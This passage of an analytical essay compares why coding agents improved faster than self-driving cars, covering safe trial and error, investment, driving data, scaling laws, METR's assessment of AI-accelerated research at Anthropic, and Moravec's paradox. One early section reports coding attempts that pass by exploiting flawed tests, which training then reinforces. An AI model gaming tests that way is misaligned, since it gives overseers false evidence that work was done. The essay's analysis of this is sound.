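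Code failures therefore do little lasting harm only if someone has built a proper container and kept a separate backup. Both precautions are routine, and a backup can undo most of the damage, but no precaution that routine could have undone the injuries in San Francisco.

### Gamed tests, production failures and supervised fleets

Low-stakes failures are much less useful for training if the tests reward the wrong behavior. Suppose that out of 100 attempts to repair a bug, 10 fix it and 5 pass by exploiting a flaw in the tests. All 15 receive the same reward, so a third of the attempts that training reinforces are cheating. If the trick is easier to repeat than the repair, its share will grow. Developers can remove faulty tests, as the Qwen Team did, but only if they notice them.

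Driving has a similar problem because a car can learn to exploit an unrealistic simulator. Gamed tests therefore do little to close the gap between the fields, but they do limit which kinds of software work benefit from safe trial and error. Erdil and colleagues, whose company Mechanize builds training environments for AI, point out that grading is easy when a good set of tests already exists, but much harder when the question is whether code will be easy to maintain or whether an agent has understood a customer who can't say exactly what they want. An agent can fail safely at such work, but no program can reliably detect the failure. The ability to fail safely is therefore a much stronger reason to expect fast progress on well-specified tasks than on the whole job, which fits METR's finding that models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment.

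Karpathy warned that bad production code can expose millions of people's data, which challenges the claim that failures in code do little harm. Patel added that coding agents work so quickly that even very rare mistakes would happen often. He put the human rate at about one driving mistake every seven years. If a company's agents did the work of 1,000 programmers and made one serious mistake for every seven years of human work, it would have one about every two and a half days. This is a good reason to keep people checking important software before release. But it hardly affects training, where most of the failures that the argument depends on happen, because an insecure program in a container has no real data to leak.

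Supervised fleets cast more doubt on the argument. Tesla's customers would be driving anyway, and they take over when the system makes a mistake. If such a fleet drove 10 billion miles a year and averaged 300 miles between disengagements, it would produce about 33 million failures a year, nearly all of them harmless. Drivers who trust the system may stop watching the road, but this added risk is far smaller than the risk of letting the same cars fail with nobody at the wheel. Yet METR found that the time horizon of Tesla's supervised driving doubled only every 20 months. If a shortage of safe failures were the main thing slowing progress in self-driving, Tesla's system should have improved much faster.

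A disengagement teaches less than a failed test because the driver's action hides what the car would have done next. Tesla also cannot repeat the same moment on the same street with a thousand different responses, except in simulation. A coding model can attempt the same real task as often as its developers like and get a score each time. Software would have this advantage even if cars could not hurt anyone. The danger to life matters more when a company decides whether a new version can drive unsupervised, because it then needs evidence about failures too rare to observe in testing.

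## People, money, data and computing power

Driving had the larger effort behind it in the years before coding agents pulled ahead, when the difference would have mattered most. This suggests that software did not pull ahead mainly because far more people were working on it, which was another reason the reader who answered Peterman gave for expecting it to move faster.

### A hundred billion dollars before Devin

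Companies had put about $100 billion into driverless vehicles by October 2022, according to *Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere* (Chafkin, 2022). That was a year and a half before Cognition announced Devin, its AI coding agent. After General Motors bought control of Cruise in 2016, Cruise alone had more than $10 billion in operating losses on less than $500 million of revenue, the San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported from GM's filings.

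Anthropic spent far less before it released Claude Code in February 2025 than Cruise lost on robotaxis. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* gives the company's 2024 revenue as $386 million and its operating loss as $2.98 billion, so its operating costs were about $3.4 billion, or about a third of Cruise's losses. That paid for everything Anthropic did that year, including serving customers who didn't write code.

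Waymo also had more staff than Anthropic. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Waymo have?*, an outside estimate, gives Waymo 2,135 employees in the third quarter of 2024, its lowest number in recent years. Anthropic had 940 at the end of that year.

These comparisons are rough. Anthropic built on years of language-model research that Google, OpenAI and others had paid for, so its budget understates what coding agents cost to develop. The totals for driving may overstate development spending. Brookings' *Gauging investment in self-driving cars* counted more than 160 deals worth nearly $80 billion in 2017, as Electrek reported, but some were acquisitions, which pay a company's former owners rather than its engineers. McKinsey's *The road ahead for mobility investment* puts disclosed investment in autonomous technology at $231 billion from 2010 to mid-2025. The three totals probably measure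 different things, since reading them as a series would mean that investment nearly stopped for five years and then more than doubled in three.

Even if only a tenth of Chafkin's $100 billion for self-driving went on research, that would still be three times Anthropic's costs for 2024. So effort alone can't explain why useful coding agents arrived so quickly once developers began building them, while driving took decades.

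### Money after the breakthrough

Since then the balance has reversed. Alphabet reports Waymo's results within Other Bets, a segment that also includes an internet-access business. Other Bets had revenue of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026), so its costs were about $2.4 billion. Anthropic's costs averaged $8.5 billion a quarter in the first half of the year.

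| | Waymo | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, late 2024 | about 2,100 | 940 |
| Staff, mid to late 2026 | about 3,400 | 5,300 |
| Operating costs per quarter, 2026 | $2.4 billion (all of Other Bets) | $8.5 billion |

Alphabet pays for both kinds of AI, so its accounts allow a comparison within one company. In the same quarter, it lost $7.66 billion on central activities, mainly AI research and development, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*. TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown* reports that it also put $51.4 billion into capital spending, mostly data centers and AI chips. Much of that equipment serves search and cloud customers, so not all of the spending counts as AI research. But Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta together expect to spend well over $700 billion in 2026, about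 three times McKinsey's total for fifteen years of autonomous technology.

Most of this money arrived after customers had begun paying for language models. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $4.59 billion in 2025. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion. By these figures, it had used about $9.4 billion of its investors' money since its founding, slightly less than Cruise lost. Revenue from customers covered much of the rest of its spending.

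The new money has probably helped to keep up the pace. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $1.2 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2025, and at least $5.9 billion in the first half of 2026. METR's time horizons were doubling every three or four months over much of that time. These two trends don't show how much of the progress came from the spending, but research effort better explains how fast coding agents have improved since 2025 than why they arrived.

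A dollar also buys less research in a robotaxi company. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026, which it said would expand its fleet and take the service to new cities (Waymo, *Accelerating our global growth*, 2026). Bloomberg had reported that $13 billion would come from Alphabet (*Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand*, 2026). In October Waymo took out its first loan, $5 billion at a reported 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark rate (Dina, *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*, 2026). On the estimates given earlier, each of its cars provides 20 to 25 rides a day, so serving many more passengers means buying many more cars. Anthropic needs more chips to serve more customers, but it can use the same chips for research when customers don't need them.

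### One model, many uses

Nobody outside the AI companies knows what coding agents cost to develop, because the underlying models have many other uses. Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* attributes much of Anthropic's growth to businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work.

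If half of Anthropic's spending on computing for training, research and internal use in early 2026 were attributed to coding, it would come to about $1.5 billion a quarter, less than the costs of Other Bets. But the coding agent would also benefit from the other half. Adding a refund rule to a booking system, for example, requires some knowledge of refunds, dates and ordinary English as well as a programming language, and the model learned much of that from text unrelated to code.

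Part of the reader's argument still holds. Everyone who improves general language models is in effect working on coding agents, even those with no interest in programming. Revenue from driving, by contrast, has to cover the whole cost of a specialized driving model, and its owner hires most of the engineers who improve it for that purpose.

General models still needed specialized training to code well, however. Daily Sabah attributes Anthropic's rise to its early decision to train its models for coding, and the Qwen Team had to build hundreds of thousands of practice tasks. Sharing costs made it much cheaper to develop models to the point where such training could work.

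### Free code and paid driving

Programmers had been posting their code online for decades before anyone trained a language model on it. The public record also includes bug reports and both failed and successful fixes, all machine-readable. AI developers must still filter this data and pay for computing, but they don't have to pay people to write it.

Driving had no such archive. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) lists the popular public datasets, which range from 15 to 1,282 hours of driving. Waymo used 447,000 hours for a study of its own, about 350 times as much as the largest dataset on that list. People drove all of those hours, a total of 5.6 million miles, by hand in Waymo's sensor-equipped cars.

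If a driver and car cost $100 an hour, which is a guess, that driving cost about $45 million. That is a large sum for a university or a small startup, but less than 0.5% of what Cruise lost. About 224 drivers working 2,000 hours each could have done the driving in a year. The scarcity of driving data therefore kept many researchers out of the field, but it doesn't explain slow progress at the companies that could afford to collect it.

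The data explanation also doesn't easily account for Tesla, whose customers record driving at little cost to the company but whose system still improved slowly. Much of any driving record is repetitive. In the 8,192 hours of driving that Naumann and colleagues assembled at Nvidia, the car was keeping to its lane 91.8% of the time, turning 5.2% of the time and changing lanes 3% of the time.

Waymo's researchers found that they could get more training data from each mile by using what a car's sensors record about the movement of surrounding vehicles. Ten miles of observing other road users improved a model about as much as two or three miles of a Waymo driver's own driving. All the observations came from Waymo's cars, so video from elsewhere might be less useful per mile.

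### Would more computing power have helped?

Language models improve fairly predictably as developers add computing power, data and model size. These relationships, called scaling laws, show how much improvement to expect from extra resources. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) looked for them in driving, using 447,000 hours of Waymo driving data.

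Researchers trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Each model received five seconds of traffic data, including the road layout, the traffic lights and the movements of nearby road users, and predicted how eight of those road users would move over the next 11 seconds. The researchers set seven computing budgets, the largest more than 100 times the smallest. Within a given budget, a bigger model can train on fewer examples, so they varied model size and the number of examples to find the best combination.

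The best achievable error fell along this curve:

L(C) = a × Cᵇ + L∞

Here C is the computing power used in training, L is the prediction error, b is negative, and L∞ is a minimum error that more computing power cannot reduce. The best model size grew in proportion to C⁰·⁶³ and the best number of training examples in proportion to C⁰·⁴⁴. With ten times the computing power, a developer should therefore make the model about 4.3 times as large and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples.

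Better predictions don't guarantee better driving, so the researchers also put the models in control of a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time. A run failed if the car collided with something or covered a much longer or shorter distance than a human driver had. Failures fell steadily as training compute rose. Earlier studies had often found that prediction scores and simulated driving did not improve together, perhaps because they compared models that differed in many ways besides size.

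Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025) says the result suggests that more data and computing can improve real-world performance, but the evidence comes from simulation. The technical report is more cautious, noting that its range of budgets was too narrow to establish whether simulated failures follow a power law. It also gives no crash rates, and its count of failures includes cars that drive too slowly as well as cars that crash.

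It is also unclear how low the floor is. It could reflect traffic that nobody could predict, in which case more effort would soon stop helping. Baniodeh and colleagues think it more likely that their dataset was too small, their examples overlapped, and the models received too little detail about each scene.

Naumann and colleagues got much less encouraging results. They trained models to plan a path directly from camera images, using from 16 to 8,192 hours of driving. The fitted curve implies that improving the smaller model's accuracy by 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, and by 5% about 273,000. By the same curve, even unlimited data would reduce the model's error by only about 7%. A larger model did help, matching the smaller one's best result with about 3,000 hours.

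In simulation, though, these models stopped improving after 256 hours of training data, and 32 times as much data did not make them drive better. They drifted off the road after about a kilometer, on highways with hardly any traffic. Neither a larger planning network nor altered training images fixed the problem. The researchers blame it partly on imitation learning, which gives a car little practice at recovering from small errors. Their system was deliberately simple and had no memory of the previous few seconds, so its results are weak evidence about the limits of Waymo's system.

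A bigger effort would probably have sped up self-driving somewhat, but a shortage of money was not the main obstacle. The figures in Waymo's study imply that its largest training runs took somewhat more than 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, which a single modern AI chip could perform in days or weeks. Cruise and Waymo could have paid for that much computation many times over in 2018, and for the driving data as well.

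Self-driving companies lacked a method that turned more data and computing power into better driving. They spent much of their early money on hand-written rules and separate modules, some of which they have since replaced with learned systems. Today's methods would probably have helped self-driving more in 2015 than another $50 billion. Similarly, an enormous budget in 2009 would not have bought a language model that could fix bugs.

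### A tenth of a second to decide

A car at 65 miles an hour covers about 95 feet every second. In the simulator that Baniodeh and colleagues used, the driving model had to choose a new action every tenth of a second. Each time, it generated 128 possible paths and picked one that was close to the others and made reasonable progress along the route.

Generating more paths improves predictions, much as a coding agent does better when it can make several attempts. The researchers varied the number of paths from 8 to 1,024 and found that a small model generating many paths could match a larger one generating few. Past a certain point, the larger model made better use of the same computing power. But the car's own computer has to do all of this before the situation on the road changes.

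Coding agents have far more time to compute than robotaxis do. The longest stretches of work that Anthropic measured lasted over 45 minutes. If a hard task needs more computation, the agent can run for longer or on more machines. A robotaxi can spend longer on a decision only after it has stopped somewhere safe, for instance while it waits for remote assistance.

Waymo's study suggests that this constraint has mattered less than it seems, at least for predicting movement and planning a path. The best models for these tasks were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computing power, so improvements from training can go into the car without overloading its computer. The constraint would tighten if developers used far more computing power for training. If the study's formula held at that scale, a thousand times as much would call for a model about 78 times larger.

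Developers can get around some of this through distillation, where a large model in a data center trains a smaller one to imitate its outputs. Waymo does this for its cars, according to *Waymo Production Autonomous Driving Deployment*, a set of unofficial notes by kvynlim. Distillation moves the compute-heavy learning off the road, but the small model still has to handle strange scenes by itself.

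### Engineers who use what they build

The people who build coding agents write software all day, so they see the agents fail in their own work and can usually tell what the agents should have done. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic counts its own use of Claude as part of its research and development costs. An engineer at a robotaxi company can ride in the cars, but would need to commute for several lifetimes to experience one serious crash. Better driving also doesn't help engineers write the next version of the software. The next section discusses whether coding agents speed up their own development.

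No study has isolated the effect of this familiarity, so it is hard to say how much it has contributed. It can't explain the timing, since programmers have always built programming tools. It may also have made agents better at the work AI engineers do than at, say, maintaining a hospital's billing system.

The two groups of engineers also overlap. Like Karpathy, Varun Mohan has worked in both fields. According to BigDATAwire's *Self-Driving Cars vs. Coding Copilots* (2024), he worked on self-driving cars at the startup Nuro before founding Codeium, which makes a coding assistant.

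### What driving now borrows

Self-driving has started to benefit from general AI research, as coding did, partly by borrowing its methods. In slides on Waymo's research, Vanhoucke describes driving as a conversation in which each road user's path is a sentence made up of small movements. A model can then predict the next movement much as a language model predicts the next word. The models in Waymo's scaling study work this way.

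Waymo also uses models trained by others, such as Genie 3 for its simulator. The part of its driving system that interprets unusual scenes can in principle also draw on knowledge from outside driving. If a model can already recognize a burning vehicle, Waymo doesn't need to film hundreds of them.

These transfers could narrow the gap in pace, because some of the billions that Google spends on general AI now also improve automated driving. But automated driving still needs driving data and long testing on real roads.

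## Whether AI that writes code speeds up its own progress

Much of AI research is software work, such as writing training code, setting up experiments, building practice tasks and fixing whatever breaks. A better coding agent lets a company do all this faster, which may bring the next agent sooner, and that agent should speed up the work again. Peterman's reader described this loop, arguing that better AI helps produce still better AI. The Qwen Team, for example, used agents to set up some of the tasks on which it trained its model.

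A car that drives better doesn't help engineers write the next version of its software. Driving does have a weaker feedback loop, because a better robotaxi attracts more riders, who bring in revenue and driving data. But people still have to use the money and data to improve the system, and Tesla improved slowly even with plenty of data.

### A faster pace or an ever faster one

Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay giving an OpenAI employee's personal view, distinguishes two ways a technology can speed up its own progress. In weak recursion, the technology is an important input into better versions of itself, as iron was for Iron Age smiths. In strong recursion, it plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. The essay argues that there is ample evidence of weak recursion in AI and almost none of strong recursion.

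Self-acceleration could raise the pace once or keep raising it. Suppose an agent's time horizon doubles every four months, and then AI makes research twice as fast. If the effect stops there, the horizon doubles every two months from then on. Now suppose instead that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before:

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

In theory, infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months, though a shortage of chips, data or ideas would slow progress well before then. But the growing speed-up would be easy to underestimate, because progress would lag behind the steady two-month pace for nearly three years before overtaking it.

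Progress can also speed up without help from AI. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. These models were better from the start and improved two to three times as fast as others. A new kind of model can therefore cause both a one-off jump and faster improvement afterward, so it is hard to tell from test scores alone whether AI is speeding up its own progress.

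### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic between mid-August and late October 2026. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR had access to test scores for unreleased models, records of improvements in training, computing budgets, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

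METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic earlier reported a factor of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

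METR estimates, again with a lot of uncertainty, that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI Anthropic would be progressing about 1.18 times as fast as before.

The case that AI helped speed up its own progress rests partly on ruling out other causes. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. The timing also fits, since scores began rising faster at about the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours. One researcher credited some promising discoveries to people being able to "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

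Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact the roughly 100-page report, and METR disclosed that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended the redactions on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the redactions mean that readers have to rely largely on METR's judgment for the 80% figure.

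METR observed weak recursion, with most of the acceleration coming from people using AI as an assistant. It concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, though it saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. This is consistent with Anthropic's figure for August, when Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research and development under human supervision.

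Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI has doubled the pace of progress, and in August the company said its models had not reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said in a stock market filing that it has crossed its threshold.

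### A larger training run and larger budgets

The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the same scores differently, as Rodriguez describes. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds that progress since October 2025 has been only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part Anthropic left unredacted. That may be true, but it gives outsiders no further reason to prefer 1.9, and the range METR considers plausible includes 1.4.

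Anthropic may also have been catching up with other companies. Its acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with theirs than when they are compared with its own earlier models. A developer that starts behind can use methods others have already shown to work, but its progress will slow once it catches up.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer a third explanation. According to Naam's summary in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, their analysis attributes a large part of the speed-up to faster-growing budgets and other resources, but doesn't settle how much AI contributed. METR's finding about computing power doesn't contradict this, because METR ruled out only faster growth in *training* compute. Anthropic also needs computing power to test ideas and to run the Claude agents that help its researchers. *Iron Makes Iron* reports that every leading AI company has enormously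 increased the computing power it uses to run models.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, tries to separate the two. Rodriguez says that Tadepalli, also an economist, had set out to cast doubt on METR's acceleration using public data and came away convinced. The dispute is over its cause. Tadepalli uses a model from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

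speed of software progress ∝ labor⁰·⁵⁵ × research compute⁰·⁴⁵

Labor here includes work by both people and AI. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas, they need more computing power to test them, so Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more. If labor and research compute grow by the same factor, labor contributes 55% of the proportional increase in speed under this formula. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's own share falls below half.

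Some of the disagreement is about how to classify the same spending. If Anthropic spends $1 million running Claude agents on experiments, an economist can record a larger budget and METR can record a larger contribution from AI, and both are right. The extra research compute that Tadepalli discusses is also partly a result of AI, because Anthropic would have had less use for it without so many ideas to test. But the distinction affects how long AI can keep speeding up its own progress. If each round requires a bigger computing budget, progress will slow when investors or customers stop paying for it, however good the agents are.

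### How much faster the researchers must be working

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

Capabilities depend on both training compute and the efficiency of the methods that use it. Suppose each had contributed half of the earlier progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate. For progress as a whole to go twice as fast, methods must improve three times as fast:

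0.5 + (0.5 × 3) = 2

Improving methods takes experiments as well as labor. If the two are equally important, the speed of improvement is proportional to the square root of the product of labor and experimental compute. With no extra compute, tripling the speed takes nine times the labor; Cotra gives a range of four to nine times. But ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the help from AI has to keep increasing to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that AI now has to multiply labor around tenfold.

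The last step in Cotra's argument is that if Claude stopped getting better tomorrow, Anthropic's progress would gradually slow down rather than continue at twice the old rate. The problems would keep getting harder, while the amount of help from Claude would stay the same.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. That is close to Cotra's figure, but METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

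Other estimates are lower. Kwa used the eightfold rise in code per engineer to estimate that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive by the second quarter of 2026. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the estimate. People surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people had overestimated how much AI helped them.

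In Cotra's model, the required increase in labor is also much smaller if Anthropic increased its experimental compute faster than before. If compute rose to three times the old trend, labor would need to rise only threefold, since 3 × 3 = 9. Anthropic is certainly using more computing power than it did, as Rodriguez notes, but it is unclear how much of the increase went to experiments and how much exceeded the earlier trend. Still, it seems more plausible that researchers became three or four times as productive with much more computing power than that they worked ten times as fast with the same amount.

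METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new methods would stop the acceleration within 12 months. It was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. It also has only a year of faster progress to study, which is too little to tell whether the pace has settled at twice the earlier rate or is still rising.

The index consists of tasks that are easy to grade, so it might overstate improvement on ordinary work. It could also understate that improvement. Rodriguez cites METR's observation that the improvement in AI's scores on mathematics tests has not sped up much, even as AI has solved problems that defeated mathematicians for decades.

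### Software was already ahead

Software got ahead of driving before the acceleration at Anthropic began in October 2025, so self-acceleration can't explain its initial lead. The time horizon of language models had been doubling about every seven months for six years when *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* appeared in March 2025. In July, METR's comparison with Tesla found software improving several times as fast.

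Coding agents also gave skilled programmers little help before then. METR (2026) reports that models from early 2025 slowed down experienced open-source developers, while more recent ones speed them up. The size of the speedup is uncertain because some developers would no longer take part in a study where they might have to work without AI, or would not submit certain tasks to it. Researchers at AI companies may have benefited sooner, since they had better models and knew how to use them. But even if AI had doubled the pace of progress throughout those six years, software horizons would have doubled every 14 months without it, still faster than the 20 months METR found for Tesla.

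The feedback loop better explains why the gap has continued to widen. It also began contributing so recently that most of what coding agents could do by late 2025 must have come from other causes, such as reasoning models, computing power and training with verifiable rewards.

### Coding agents at a self-driving company

Self-driving companies write a great deal of software, so coding agents could speed up their work too. Suppose software takes up 40% of a self-driving program's calendar time, and agents make that part five times faster. It then takes 8% of the original time, while the other 60% takes as long as before:

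1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.08) ≈ 1.47

The whole program would go 1.47 times as fast. If agents did the software work instantly, the program would still go only 1.67 times as fast, because the other 60% of the work would remain. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

| Software's share of calendar time | Software twice as fast | Software five times as fast | Software instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.25 |
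| 40% | 1.25 | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 2.78 | 5 |

The 40% is only an illustration. Self-driving companies don't appear to have published how their engineers divide their time or how much coding agents have helped them. Google says that AI generates 75% of its new code, but Waymo is a separate company within Alphabet, and the share of code generated by AI doesn't measure how fast development goes. Waymo's engineers probably use coding agents, as many programmers do, but it is unknown whether this has sped up improvements in its cars' driving.

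If Tesla's horizon had been doubling every 20 months and its development became 1.47 times as fast, the doubling time would fall to 13.6 months. Coding agents would still be improving about three or four times as quickly as driving.

Faster programming barely shortens several steps in automating driving. A car needs an hour to collect an hour of driving data. At its current pace, Waymo would need more than 16 months to drive the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, however quickly engineers wrote the software being tested. Expanding to a new city requires cars, depots and permits. After one of its cars lost sight of a police officer directing traffic, Waymo took four months to start sending out a fix. It hasn't said how much of that time it spent on programming, but it also had to make sure the new behavior was safe at other junctions.

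AI research has slow steps too, since a large training run takes time no matter how quickly an engineer writes its code. But Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and it can test many ideas at once by using more chips. Waymo can collect miles faster by adding cars, but it has to buy them, keep them busy and accept the risk of putting new software on more streets.

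The formula assumes that the slow work stays the same size and does not overlap with the programming. In practice, engineers can write one version while cars test another. Coding agents could also help to build more realistic simulators, and if regulators and companies trusted these enough, they might need fewer real miles. Suppose this cut the slow part from 60% of the original time to 40%:

1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.08) ≈ 2.08

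The program would then go about twice as fast, a bigger gain than making all the programming instant. General AI research might help in the same way, as it did when Waymo built its simulator on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. Coding agents may therefore help driving most by reducing the amount of road testing needed.

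## Whether software engineering is harder than driving

Iteration safety, research effort and self-acceleration all concern the conditions under which AI improves. Ryan Peterman's reply to the reader was about the work itself. As an argument about automation, it depends on a third step that Peterman did not state:

1. Fewer people can program than can drive.
2. So programming is harder for people than driving.
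3. Work that is harder for people is also harder for machines.
4. So programming is harder to automate than driving.

Statement 2 doesn't strictly follow from statement 1, because a skill can be rare for reasons other than being hard to learn. Few people in medieval Europe could read, mostly because few went to school. But programming does take most people much longer to learn than driving, so statement 2 is probably true anyway. The argument therefore depends on whether statement 3 is true.

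### Arithmetic, chess, Go and walking

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, uses two examples to illustrate that a task's difficulty for humans correlates at best weakly with its difficulty for AI. Computers could multiply two ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, which hardly anyone can do in their head, but software did not match people at drawing a box around each cat in a photograph, a task anyone can do, until the 2010s.

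Chess and Go are both very hard for people, and champions at either game usually need a decade or more of training. Yet IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a machine did not beat a top Go player until 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol. The 19 years between them have more to do with how computers search than with how people learn. A chess player has about 35 legal moves to choose from and a Go player about 250, so looking four turns ahead means considering:

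35⁴ ≈ 1.5 million positions in chess

250⁴ ≈ 3.9 billion positions in Go

A chess program can also estimate roughly who is winning by counting the pieces. No method that simple works in Go, so AlphaGo had to learn to judge positions.

Most children walk at about the age of one, without lessons. In 2015, two-legged robots were still falling over at a DARPA contest where they had to open doors and climb stairs. Robots have improved a great deal since, but how easy people find these skills was a poor guide to how hard they would be to automate.

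### Moravec's paradox

Researchers call this pattern Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. He wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to make computers perform at an adult's level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility.

Moravec's explanation, which AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* quotes at length, is evolutionary. He says a billion years of experience of the world has gone into the parts of the brain that handle seeing and moving. Those parts do an enormous amount of work, but people are not aware of it, so seeing and moving feel effortless. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and people are still bad at it, so it feels hard even when it takes little computation. A computer inherits neither ability, so how hard a task is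 for a person is a poor guide to how hard it will be for a machine.

If the paradox held as a general rule, it would reverse Peterman's argument, because programming would be easier to automate precisely because people find it harder. But AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter skeptical of dramatic AI forecasts, objects that nobody has tested the rule. A proper test would need a fair sample of tasks, and AI researchers mostly discuss the ones where people and machines differ. They have little reason to mention tic-tac-toe, which is easy for both, or predicting stock prices, which is hard for both. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From the Availability Heuristic* similarly argues that people remember the cases that surprised them and forget the rest.

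This bias could be large enough to reverse the true relationship. Suppose there were only 100 tasks, divided like this:

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 40 | 10 |
| Hard for people | 10 | 40 |

In this invented example, 40 of the 50 tasks that people find hard are also hard for machines, so Peterman's premise would be right 80% of the time. Someone who remembered only the 20 surprising tasks would think it was always wrong. The real proportions would depend on how one counted tasks. Still, the criticism of Moravec's paradox restores some plausibility to Peterman's premise, though not enough to settle which of two particular jobs will be automated first.

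AI as Normal Technology also doubts the evolutionary story. The reasoning programs that Moravec admired, such as STRIPS from the 1970s, solved problems like stacking blocks, where programmers could write down every rule. They broke down in open-ended settings because they lacked common sense, one of the abilities that was supposed to be hard for machines. The essay suggests that reasoning may depend on the older abilities instead of being a separate skill. It puts more weight on whether a field has fixed rules and gives machines fast, accurate feedback. By that standard, programming includes both closed and open-ended problems. Writing a function that has a good set of tests is almost as closed a problem as chess, while deciding how a hospital's billing system should treat a disputed charge is open-ended.

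Moravec's paradox also has a poor record as a forecast. Computer vision was a standard example of a task that would be hard for machines, until performance rose sharply in 2012 and 2013. Most of the ideas behind the breakthrough predated Moravec's book, but researchers had only recently begun to run them on graphics chips.

In 2017 the AI researcher Andrew Ng offered a rule of thumb, which he called highly imperfect, that AI could probably automate almost anything a typical person does with less than a second of thought. Most driving decisions take less than a second and most decisions about code take longer, so Ng's rule implied that driving would be automated before software engineering, the reverse of the order implied by Moravec's.

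### Coffee, freelance jobs and long videos

METR's time horizons depend on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI, a narrower version of Peterman's premise. This holds on average within software, although Nguyen and Fithian found almost no increase in difficulty between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30.

The time a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI when the tasks come from different fields. METR (2026) puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. GPT-5, released at around the same time, had a horizon of about three hours on software, or 90 times as long. The difference between the models can't explain much of that gap.

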